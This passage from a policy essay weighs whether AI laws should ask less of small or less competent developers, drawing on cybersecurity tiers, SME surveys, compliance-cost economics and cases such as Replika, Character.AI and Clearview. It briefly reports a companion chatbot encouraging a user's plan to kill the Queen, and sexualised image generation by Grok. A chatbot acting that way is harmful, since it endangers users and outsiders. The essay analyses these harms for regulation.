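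At least two of the six still had gaps in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had no published framework and told Mistral to publish a full one. In November 2026 Mistral signed another voluntary pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the pledge is too weak. Signing suggests that a company knows about the risks, which would count towards threat awareness, but it's weak evidence of good practice.

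The two published frameworks also show that it is hard to judge whether a policy is complete. METR finds seven of its nine common elements in Magic's policy. Magic names the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, such as helping a non-expert make a pandemic virus, and says when it would halt development. One of the two missing elements is a commitment to try to draw out the model's full abilities during tests, so that the results don't understate them.

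Cohere's framework contains only four of the nine elements, and none of them is a condition for halting development or release. But it covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which Cohere's products may well be more likely to cause. A scheme that counted elements would rank Magic above Cohere. That ranking would be right if the main worry were a catastrophe, but a company planning to use a model for recruitment might reasonably prefer Cohere's list.

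Magic's example shows that a very small developer can write a fairly serious policy. But METR's comparison covers only what the policies contain, and a company can publish a good policy without following it.

### The OECD sorts firms that use AI

The nearest existing scheme classifies small firms by how they use AI rather than how safely they build it. The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* proposes sorting firms by their digital maturity (roughly, how much of their work involves digital tools), the complexity of their AI tools, and how widely they use those tools.

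The scheme has four classes. Novices use off-the-shelf AI for isolated tasks, such as writing advertisements. Optimisers also use mostly off-the-shelf AI, but across several parts of the business. Explorers try out customised AI on a limited scale. Champions use customised AI or agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) in most of what they do.

*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) applied the scheme in a survey of 2,018 SMEs in 12 countries. Online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten distributed the questionnaire in late 2025 and early 2026. About 61% of the firms used AI. Of those users, 76% were novices, 15.3% optimisers, 5% explorers and 3.6% champions.

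The sample wasn't representative, as Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge. All the firms already did business on digital platforms, and 42% were retailers. Japan supplied 1,376 of the responses and the United States only 23. The shares for the four classes come from 1,240 responses, about three-quarters of them Japanese. These shares also appear to depend on only two questions, one about the scope of a firm's AI use and one about its most complex tool, with digital maturity measured separately. The survey is decent evidence that many small firms use AI in simple ways, but the percentages could be quite different in another sample.

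The OECD's classes, like the cybersecurity classes, are meant to match firms with support. The G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* suggests affordable internet access and entry-level training for novices. For optimisers, it suggests help coordinating their projects and guidance on safe use. It says explorers need computing power, good data and specialists, while champions, which it calls "AI Transformers", need frameworks for expanding responsibly.

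This works badly as a guide to safety. Firm A might count as a novice if it only used AI to send CVs to a standard model, although it is the only one of the three with high-risk duties under the AI Act. Firms B and C would probably be explorers or champions, since they build or customise their own models. If Firm C were an explorer, it would be a candidate for more computing power and better biological data, which could make its model more useful both to drug companies and to someone designing a virus. The blueprint recommends responsible AI in general, but its advice for explorers doesn't mention safety tests.

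The survey's cybersecurity results also suggest that firms that adopt AI aren't necessarily cautious. Although most of the firms used AI, 46% had minimal or no security measures, and only 7% had an outside expert assess their security at least annually. In the Japanese sample, firms with stronger security also tended to be more digitally mature, so competence in the two areas may rise together to some extent. But most of these firms deploy AI rather than develop it, and protecting systems from hackers requires different skills from checking how a model will behave.

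### Who would do the sorting?

The easiest approach is to let firms classify themselves. In the OECD's pilot tool, *Is your business AI-ready?* (2026), a manager answers questions about the firm's tools, staff skills and management of AI risks, and after about five minutes sees a profile and a list of government support programmes. The tool stores no data, which probably makes managers more willing to answer honestly. If they misjudge their firm, they may spend a morning on an unsuitable course.

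To base legal duties on the classification, a regulator would at least need to see the answers. It would also need protection against honest mistakes, such as the salon owner's high rating of her own security. Firm B's engineers could easily make the same mistake, since people who are good at building models may assume they're also good at making them safe.

A form could help by asking for facts, such as when the firm last tested its model for dangerous behaviour, who ran the test and what the model got wrong. Firm B would have to leave these boxes blank, however confident its engineers were. But someone would still have to judge whether the test described in a completed form was any good.

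Outside assessors could judge developers' safety competence. If assessing each of the 5,862 AI companies in the British government's count took two working days, the work would take 11,724 days, or about 53 people working for a year. The cost would be modest for a government. Finding the people could be harder, because anyone who can judge a safety test can probably also run one, so assessing firms would take them away from testing models. The Pentagon's scheme for contractors faced a similar shortage of qualified assessors.

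Regulators could save effort by classifying firms from documents alone, much as METR checks which elements a policy contains, but this would work only for a while. A firm can now get a chatbot to write a plausible safety policy in a few minutes, and Bianchini and colleagues found that 21% of SMEs already use generative AI to make up for missing digital skills. A document check would then mostly identify the firms that hadn't asked a chatbot for a policy.

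If competent firms had more duties, Firm C could also stay in a lower class by leaving its safety policy unwritten.

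## Does a small AI developer pose or face smaller dangers than a large one?

The average small AI developer probably poses less danger than the average large one, since it has fewer users and usually a weaker model. But some small developers are very dangerous, and headcount is a poor way to find them. The analogy with cybersecurity is limited here because a small firm with weak cybersecurity mostly endangers itself, while a small AI developer can hurt people who have no connection to it.

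### Victims and sources

A cyberattack on the hair salon would mainly hurt the salon, but a small firm's weak security can also harm other people. Attackers may steal customers' details or use a small supplier to reach a bigger company. Of the 22,000 confirmed breaches analyzed in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 48% involved a third party, such as a supplier of software or services. According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the British government's annual survey, only 15% of businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers.

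Harm of this kind usually requires an attacker, but an AI developer can do harm without one. Firm A's CV-screening tool could unfairly reject thousands of job applicants even if the firm's computers were secure and the tool worked as intended.

The effect of lighter obligations for a small firm depends on who bears the risk. The salon owner can reasonably decide that a monitoring system isn't worth the money, since most of the risk is hers. Firm A can't accept a risk on behalf of the applicants in the same way. Shojaifar and Järvinen designed their classes for firms in the salon's position. Compulsory schemes such as NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act are a better precedent for Firm A, because legislators wrote them largely for firms whose failures hurt other people.

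### Attacks by firm size

Even in cybersecurity, size is only a rough guide to threat exposure. DSIT surveyed British businesses in late 2025 about the previous 12 months:

| | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a breach or attack | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Suffered a cyber crime | 17% | 24% | 41% | 48% |

Larger firms report more attacks, but the difference is small compared with the difference in headcount. A firm with 500 staff has 100 times as many people to trick as a firm with five, but on these figures it is only about 1.6 times as likely to report a breach or attack and 2.8 times as likely to suffer a cyber crime. The true difference may be even smaller, because small firms probably notice fewer of the attacks on them.

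At least half of the affected businesses said their most disruptive attack cost them nothing. The most expensive 5% of cases cost at least £4,000 for micro and small businesses and at least £10,000 for medium and large ones, though losing £4,000 probably hurts a salon more than losing £10,000 hurts a company with 500 staff.

Large companies may be more likely than small ones to fall victim to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, even though most known victims are small. Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds* gives Verizon's figure that 96% of known ransomware victims were small or medium-sized businesses (SMEs). But nearly all firms are small. If SMEs made up 99.8% of companies everywhere, as they do in Europe, the other 0.2% would account for 4% of the victims. A large company would then be about 20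 times as likely as an SME to be a known victim. This is a rough calculation, because Verizon's cases aren't a random sample and its definition of a small business may differ from the EU's.

The British figures also don't support the claim that attacks on small firms are rising, which Rombaldo Junior and colleagues found researchers repeating without new evidence. Among British businesses, most of which are tiny, the share reporting a breach or attack was 43% in both of the last two surveys, down from 50% in the survey before those.

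Many attackers don't seem to choose their victims by size. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon's analysts describing many attacks on small firms as "opportunistic in nature" and giving more weight to stolen passwords and unpatched software than to a victim's industry or revenue. This supports the cybersecurity classifications' focus on competence, because a firm of any size can update its software promptly.

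More determined attackers choose a firm for what it has. In Verizon's data, money was the motive for essentially all breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, while espionage was a motive in 71% of breaches at utilities and 21% of those in education.

### Small developers with millions of users

A developer's headcount is an even worse guide to the harm its AI can do. Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner, had about 30 million registered users in 2024, while its developer had roughly 60 staff. In December 2021 one user, Jaswant Singh Chail, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with his Replika companion, which had encouraged the plan. He was mentally ill, so it is hard to know how much the chatbot contributed, but the person in danger was not a Replika user. In 2025 Italy's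 data protection authority fined the developer €5 million, partly because it had no effective way of keeping children off the service.

Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, had about 130 staff and 20 million monthly users in 2024. By headcount, it could have been an SME under EU law. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of the characters. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

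The facial-recognition company Clearview AI began with its founders and a couple of hired engineers. By January 2020, according to the New York Times, it had collected more than three billion photographs from the internet, and over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its tool in the previous year. In 2022 a mistaken match led police to arrest a man in Georgia for thefts in Louisiana, and he spent nearly a week in jail. Like most people in Clearview's database, he had not agreed to be included.

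The smallest developer in this group was apparently one person, an anonymous programmer who released DeepNude in 2019. The app used openly available research code to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. He withdrew it within days after it became widely known, but copies kept circulating and imitators followed. The research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. That month, families in Almendralejo, Spain, discovered that boys had used such an app on photographs of more than 20 local girls. The people behind these services usually hide their identities, so their staff numbers are mostly unknown, but the EU's ban on such services sensibly applies to developers of every size.

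Small developers can reach many people because serving another user takes hardly any extra staff. Replika had about 500,000 registered users per employee, and Character.AI had about 150,000 monthly users per employee. A salon might serve a few hundred customers per employee.

These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they don't show how often small developers cause harm. For every company like Clearview, there are probably hundreds of small firms whose AI does routine work such as sorting invoices. Still, a law that exempted every developer with fewer than 250 staff would have missed some of the best-known harms from AI. The number of users would have been a much better warning sign than the number of employees.

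### Biology models with few safeguards

Counting users wouldn't measure the danger from Firm C, because a single customer could use its biology model to do catastrophic harm. Researchers at a real company, the small American firm Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, raised a similar concern in 2022 when they warned that their drug-discovery model could propose toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, as readily as useful ones. They made none of these molecules, and producing a molecule takes much more than designing it.

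Documented safeguards on biological AI models are rare. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data or restricting who could use the model, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment from before release.

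The database also includes the most advanced general-purpose language models, which raise the average because 95% of them had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Little seems to have changed since an earlier, smaller count reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), which found that fewer than 3% of about 360 models had safeguards.

These percentages may overstate the problem. Epoch AI relied on language models to extract most of the data from scientific papers, and a developer may have taken precautions that its paper doesn't mention. Many of the models also probably don't need safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading biological tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 as a high concern and thought another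 15 needed case-by-case assessment. Missing safeguards may not matter much for the rest, which make up about half of the leading tools and presumably a larger share of obscure ones.

Some existing safeguards are weak. For example, if a developer leaves dangerous data out of the training but publishes the model's parameters, someone else can restore the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on that data.

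Epoch AI has training-compute estimates for only a few of the models. The estimates range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, so even the largest model used a hundredth of the computing power at which California's law starts to apply. Epoch AI thinks progress in these models depends more on good data than on computing power, which may be even less relevant to misuse. A small group with an unusual dataset could therefore build something that a richer group couldn't.

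Universities built most of these models, although companies were more prominent among the best-known ones. This makes it harder to apply a law whose tiers depend on the size of an enterprise. If six biologists at a university with 20,000 staff publish a model, the law would have to treat them as either a tiny developer or an enormous one, and neither classification would indicate what the model can do.

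How a developer releases its model probably matters more than how many people it employs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that openly available biological tools and data are more worrying than those of drug companies, which already restrict access. Firm C would increase its hazard more by publishing its model than by hiring 300 people. RAND is planning a calculator that would estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and the developer's release plans, presumably without using the developer's headcount.

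### Stronger open models and bigger projects

Two developments are weakening whatever link remains between a developer's size and how dangerous it is. The first is the quality of open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far they lag behind closed models by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

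Other estimates are mostly longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about four months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models' hacking skills. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, possibly because some developers had trained their models on the public questions. Raschka points out that the leading laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

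On any of these estimates, a small developer can start with a model that would have led the field less than a year earlier. Firm B's fine-tuned version would keep nearly all of the original's ability, and Firm B would pay only for the fine-tuning. Running the largest models takes expensive hardware, but a firm can rent it or use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that techniques like distillation preserve much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

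In Firm B's defense, if anyone can already download the original model, Firm B adds only the danger its changes create. That danger might be trivial, but it could be serious if Firm B made the model much better at writing malicious code or damaged its safeguards. The amount of harm depends on the change, and a team of 12 can make the same change as a team of 1,200.

The second development is that AI agents can do much of the work that used to require a large team. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes converting Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs with 535,496 lines of code, into the programming language Rust. He spent 11 days supervising up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices. He estimates that three engineers would have taken about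 a year to do the job by hand.

This was an unusually favourable case. Sumner works for Anthropic and could use a model that wasn't yet public. He had a complete program to copy and an existing set of tests with more than a million checks, which showed the agents when they had made a mistake. Even so, the new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. A small firm building a new product would have no such tests, and checking that a program still runs is much easier than checking that a model is safe.

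But the project shows that a staff count can mislead. Under EU law, a firm with 12 employees and 64 AI agents running continuously would still be a small enterprise if its finances were modest.

### The case for using size anyway

A developer's size is still some guide to the danger it poses. The most capable models come from a few rich laboratories. On Raschka's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. A lead of a few months may matter for safety, because a large developer will probably be the first to build a model with a new dangerous ability. If that developer tests the model properly, everyone else may get some warning before small firms can download something similar.

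Large developers' mistakes can also spread further. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Few small "nudification" services could do that much harm so quickly.

Suppose there are 2,000 small developers and 20 large ones, and that 5% of the small ones and half of the large ones build something that could seriously hurt outsiders. A large developer is then ten times as likely to be dangerous as a small one. Yet 100 of the 110 dangerous developers are small, because there are so many more small developers. Most ransomware victims are small firms for the same reason.

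Whether that matters depends on how much harm each developer does. If a dangerous large developer does 100 times as much harm as a dangerous small one, the small ones cause 9% of the harm, and a legislature could make a decent case for exempting them. If it does twice as much, they cause 83%. The ratio is probably high for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad advice from a chatbot. For biological weapons it could be close to one, because a virus designed with a small firm's model would be just as deadly.

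A regulator with ten inspectors should therefore probably visit the largest developers first. That priority would not justify permanently exempting Firm C from having to find out what its model can do.

### Who would steal from a small AI firm?

The danger a firm faces can be very different from the danger it poses. Firm A's most likely attackers are ordinary criminals, since it has no model of its own to steal. Firm B has a model, but anyone can already download it, so its main worry should be that someone might break into its account and replace the published model with a sabotaged version.

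Firm C has the most to protect. If it keeps its model private, a rival might want to steal the model for commercial reasons. A terrorist group or a hostile state might want it for more harmful purposes. Such an attack is probably unlikely, but a 12-person company that trains its staff to spot phishing emails would have little chance against a state's best hackers.

RAND (2024) studied how to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned parameters that determine how an AI model behaves. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and divided attackers into five categories by their skill and resources. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, they identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights. They then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker:

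| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminals and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND's levels are based on what the attacker can do, whereas Shojaifar and Järvinen's five classes of small firms are based on what the defender knows. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out detailed requirements for the top level, also defines that level by the attackers it could plausibly stop. If a state wanted Firm C's model badly enough, Firm C would need level 5, even if it had never employed a security specialist. A much larger company with a model nobody wanted could settle for level 1 or 2.

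A small model can be easier to steal than a large one. RAND's study is about the most advanced models, and it assumes that their weights can take up terabytes, which makes it easier to notice someone copying them. That assumption doesn't fit Firm C. Most of the biology models in Epoch AI's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. At two bytes each, three billion parameters take up six gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

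A thief may not need the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the same approach to the ideas and techniques behind AI systems, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation. They mainly recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people know everything. That would be difficult at Firm C, where 12 colleagues share an office and probably discuss the model with each other. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of these measures might take years and need government support.

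Firm C could avoid all this by publishing its model because, as RAND points out, guarding individual copies of a public model has no value. A law that required developers to protect dangerous models from theft would therefore also need a rule about publishing them. Otherwise, a firm that couldn't afford the security could comply by publishing its model, which would make it available to would-be thieves as well.

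## Should a firm with little capacity to comply be asked to do less?

A firm with little capacity to comply should sometimes be asked to do less, but low capacity is a weak reason to drop a safeguard that protects other people. A firm that struggles to meet a duty has a good claim to simpler forms, more time or outside help. Whether the law should excuse it from the duty altogether depends mainly on how much harm the duty prevents.

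The analogy with cybersecurity also fails here. Shojaifar and Järvinen gave the least competent firms the most help. If a legislature gave the least competent AI developers the fewest duties, it would put the fewest checks on the firms most likely to make mistakes. There is still a serious case for lighter duties.

### Fixed costs and small firms

Many compliance costs are fixed, or nearly so. Finding out what the law requires takes about as long at a firm of 12 people as at one of 12,000. A cost of €200,000 is 20% of turnover for a firm with a turnover of €1 million, but 0.2% for one with a turnover of €100 million.

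*Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) reviewed studies of American regulation, most of which fit this pattern. One estimated that federal rules cost firms with fewer than 20 staff $6,975 per employee in 2000, 60% more than they cost larger firms. Bradford also warned that these estimates are easy to bias, because an agency that wants a rule has a reason to underestimate its cost and firms that dislike the rule have a reason to exaggerate it.

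Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act vary widely. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system, which it assumed would cost €170,000 to supply. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, put the total for a small business at up to €400,000.

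Most of the gap comes from the cost of a quality-management system. CEPS (2021), the research institute whose study both sides drew on, estimated that an entirely new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance comes to about €400,000, which is probably where the think tank got its figure. The Commission left this cost out. Its staff argued that counting it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had a quality-management system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

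CEPS called the €400,000 estimate too high, because a firm pays the full cost only if it starts from nothing, and its later products cost less. That criticism is fair for a bank or a maker of medical devices, but Firm A, the invented 12-person company that sells a CV-screening tool, probably does start from nothing. ISACA's *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs* repeats the €400,000 figure and assumes that small firms make a profit of 10% of turnover. On those numbers, compliance would cost a firm with a turnover of €4 million a year's profit.

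The true cost for Firm A is probably between the two estimates. The amended act lets the firm scale its quality-management system to its size and use simpler documents, which should cost much less than the full system that CEPS priced. Still, €7,000 is unlikely to cover everything.

More recent work describes the burden but gives no new estimate of its cost. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports interviews with companies and civil society organisations about the act. The online bank N26 said that the required assessment overlapped by about 90% with banking rules it already followed. By contrast, the head of a health-technology company said that a start-up making high-risk products had to hire a regulatory officer on the same day as its chief technologist. Just after the postponement of the high-risk duties took effect in late July 2026, the trade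 association ACT (2026) complained that the delay wouldn't make the duties any cheaper. It cited a cost of hundreds of thousands of euros per product and attributed this to Commission impact assessments, but the figure looks like the old quality-management estimate.

These costs would fall on a minority of small firms. According to Ireland's Department of Enterprise, the Commission concluded in 2021 that the act wouldn't affect most SMEs, because only high-risk uses would bring new obligations. Firm A would still be affected, because its only product is high-risk.

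AI tools should be making compliance cheaper, which the 2021 estimates don't take into account. A chatbot can draft a testing procedure in minutes, and an AI agent can generate thousands of paired CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. If half of a €200,000 bill is for drafting documents, and AI cuts that half by 80%, the bill would fall to €120,000. Somebody at the firm still has to check the drafts and understand the test results, so the savings will probably be smallest at firms where nobody can tell whether a test is good.

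### When is a safeguard worth its cost?

A simple rule is to require a safeguard when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Bradford used this rule to work out when exemptions for small firms make sense.

Suppose that a safeguard costs €50,000 to set up, plus €1 for each user, and prevents €6 of expected harm for each user. A product with 1,000 users would need €51,000 of safeguards to prevent €6,000 of harm, which is a bad bargain. With 100,000 users, €150,000 would prevent €600,000 of harm. More generally, if *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the cost per user and *h* the harm prevented per user, the safeguard is worth requiring when the number of users *n* satisfies

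*n* > *F* / (*h* − *c*).

Here the threshold is 50,000 / (6 − 1), or 10,000 users. Bradford showed that such a threshold exists whether small firms cause more or less than their share of the harm. As a firm shrinks towards nothing, the harm it can do shrinks too, but the fixed cost stays the same, so below some size the rule costs more than it is worth. Adding a lighter tier for medium-sized firms lowers the threshold for a full exemption but doesn't remove it.

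Brock and Evans (1985) reached a similar conclusion in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, using a different model in which the regulator taxes harmful activity and collecting the tax is costly for everyone. When larger firms have lower compliance costs relative to their size, tiered rules can sometimes make some people better off than uniform rules would, and nobody worse off. But they also warned, in a passage Bradford quotes, that tiering can preserve "inefficient small businesses whose operation decreases social welfare".

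These results support exemptions for small firms in general, but they don't show that "small" should mean few employees. Bradford argued that a law should measure size by whatever makes the benefits of regulation grow, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or the amount of pollution for pollution rules. Turnover or headcount is an adequate substitute only if it closely tracks that measure. Headcount would have been a poor substitute for Replika and Character.AI, whose few dozen or hundred staff served millions of people.

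Bradford's argument also depends on the harm shrinking towards zero as the firm gets smaller. That is reasonable for factories, since a factory with no output emits no smoke. It fails for Firm C, the invented company with a biology model, because one malicious customer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the danger stays high however small the firm gets, an exemption may not make sense at any size.

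### Equal costs, different hazards

Two hypothetical cases show why a firm's capacity alone is not enough to decide whether it should be asked to do less. Firm A and a company that sells an invoice-sorting tool each have 12 staff, a turnover of €1 million and nobody who can test an AI system properly. Each would have to pay an outside tester €50,000, which is 5% of its turnover.

| | Invoice sorter | Firm A's CV screener |
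|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Chance of a serious fault | 10% | 10% |
| Harm if there is one | €100,000 in late and mistaken payments | €2.5 million: 500 applicants each lose a chance worth €5,000 |
| Chance that the test catches it | 80% | 80% |
| Expected harm prevented | €8,000 | €200,000 |
| Require the test? | No | Yes |

The firms have the same capacity and face the same bill, but the test is worth requiring only for Firm A.

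Capacity matters in some cases. Suppose a firm with its own testers could run the test for €10,000. The invoice sorter still shouldn't have to run it, since the test would prevent only €8,000 of harm, and Firm A should have to run it with or without its own testers. Competence would change the answer only if the test prevented between €10,000 and €50,000 of harm. In that range, it makes sense to ask more of the competent firm. Outside it, measuring a firm's competence wouldn't help a regulator decide whether to require the test.

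Bradford didn't think a firm should be excused from a precaution just because it can't afford it. If the precaution is worth far more than it costs, a firm that can't pay for it may be doing more harm than good, and closing the firm could be the efficient result. He counted the cost of closure too, including the lost value of what the firm would have produced. If Firm A can't afford the €50,000 test, and closing the firm would cost everybody involved a total of €150,000, closure would still cost less than the €200,000 of harm the test prevents.

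Small firms may find it cheaper to merge than to comply separately or close. In Bradford's example, complying with a rule would cost each of five small firms 100 and prevent harm worth 90 at each, which favors exempting them if they stay separate. If they merged, at a cost of 50, the combined firm could comply for 350. The total cost of 400 would be less than the 450 of harm prevented, but an exemption would remove the firms' reason to merge. Small AI developers could get some of the same savings by sharing a tester without merging.

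The rule is much harder to apply to Firm C. Suppose that its model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, and that we value each life at €3 million. The expected harm is €300,000 a year. A €50,000 evaluation that halved the risk would prevent €150,000 of harm, so the law should require it. If the chance is instead 1 in a million, the evaluation would prevent only €15,000 of harm, and the law should not require it. Nobody can currently tell probabilities this small apart, so I don't think any formula can settle the question. A legislature that is especially averse to catastrophic risk could reasonably require a basic evaluation anyway, partly because the result would help narrow down the probability.

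### What thresholds did elsewhere

Economists have studied several laws that ask less of smaller firms, and the results give some idea of how AI developers might respond.

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, including requirements to create a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found a bulge of firms just below the threshold and a sharp drop at 50. They inferred that the laws cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The 3.4% loss came mainly from higher unemployment, and partly from productive firms staying too small.

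The bulge may come mostly from firms under-reporting their staff. Garicano and colleagues used the staff numbers that employers declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted the employees in payroll records instead, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their staff jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one, firms with 51 left out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

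Firms seem to have avoided obligations by reporting false numbers. The share with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* workforce passed 49. Garicano and colleagues considered evasion and said their results held up, but their estimate of the economic cost now looks doubtful, since many of the firms that supposedly stayed small had miscounted their employees. For AI law, the evasion is at least as worrying as stunted growth would have been, because if firms can get away with misreporting something as easy to count as employees, they could surely misreport their safety competence.

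In American counties that failed national air-quality standards, polluting plants had to install particular equipment, and the rules and their enforcement were stricter for bigger plants. Becker and Henderson (2000), in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, found that these counties got 26% to 45% fewer new plants in polluting industries. The rules also shifted production towards single-plant firms, which faced less regulation. They concluded that the shift to small new plants made pollution worse, as did lenient treatment of old plants.

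Some of the missing plants may have opened in cleaner counties. Curtis, Miao and colleagues point out that the early studies of these rules, including this one, didn't directly address this movement. The shift towards small plants also wasn't uniform. Becker and Henderson reported in a 1997 working paper that new plants in the strict counties started out 50% to 100% larger than new plants elsewhere, apparently because getting a permit encouraged firms to invest more up front.

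The AI equivalent would be risky work moving to exempt developers. It could move more easily than a factory, since anyone with a rented computer can fine-tune an open-weight model. If the law required large companies to test their fine-tuned models but exempted Firm B, a customer who wanted a model with fewer safeguards could go to Firm B. The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start is similar to the lenient treatment of old plants.

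The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, makes few exceptions for small firms. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared companies outside the EU that had more European consumers with those that had fewer, before and after enforcement began in 2018. Profits fell by 2.1% at technology companies with more European consumers, while sales didn't change, which suggests that compliance costs were the cause rather than lost customers. Smaller companies bore most of the burden.

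Frey and Presidente don't claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the fall, and their data over-represent large, old and productive firms. In an earlier version of the study, reported by Tech Monitor, profits fell by about 12% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones. Those figures are probably too high, since the later paper's overall estimate is much lower.

Other studies find substantial costs. Koski and Valmari estimated in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance* that profit margins at data-intensive European firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at similar American firms. Johnson (2024) reviewed the research and reports that the law sped up firms' exit from the market, slowed the entry of new ones and hurt competition. None of these results includes the value of better privacy, so we can't use them to judge whether the law was worth it.

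Frey and Presidente found that the effect on profits faded about a year after enforcement began. If most of the cost of complying with a new AI law comes from setting up, small firms mainly need money and time at the start, and a permanent exemption would be excessive because the problem is temporary.

### Paying firms to stay incompetent

If duties rise with a firm's competence, becoming competent gets more expensive. Suppose a safety lead costs €80,000 a year, and hiring one would move Firm B out of the low-capacity tier and add €60,000 a year in duties. The hire would then cost €140,000 a year. A founder who was undecided at €80,000 would probably decide against it.

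Size thresholds have a similar problem, but a factory that stays small to avoid a rule at least pollutes less. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, showed that a firm's incentive to shrink below a threshold can therefore be too weak as well as too strong. Higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a larger exemption either, because costs that discourage harmful production do some good. Staying incompetent doesn't limit harm in this way, because Firm B could refuse to learn anything about safety while its model gained a million users.

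Defenders of capacity-based duties can reply that few firms would stay ignorant just to save on compliance, because competence also helps a firm win customers, get insurance and avoid embarrassing failures. That is probably true of Firm A, since large employers will ask how it tests its rankings. The reply is less convincing for Firm B, which gives its model away and may never hear from the people it harms.

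A better reply is to make the lighter duties temporary. If they expire after two years regardless of what the firm has learned, the firm gains nothing in the long run by staying ignorant. The Pentagon did something similar when it gave contractors 180 days to close their remaining security gaps. But a firm could still close and reopen under another name, so the regulator would have to track the people and the product as well as the company.

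Competence is also hard to measure. The French firms had a fairly precise number to report, and many still got it wrong in their own favour. Competence is vaguer, so a law that relied on firms' own answers would burden overconfident firms, like the hair and beauty salon, and excuse dishonest firms that understated their competence.

Asking for facts, such as whether the firm employs a tester, would help, but firms can change those facts too. Firm B could move its only safety expert to a sister company, or pay her as an occasional consultant.

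The third objection is that an applicant whom Firm A unfairly rejects has lost as much as one rejected by a multinational's software. She didn't choose the developer and probably doesn't know its name. Telling her that nobody at the firm knew how to test for bias would make the rejection seem worse.

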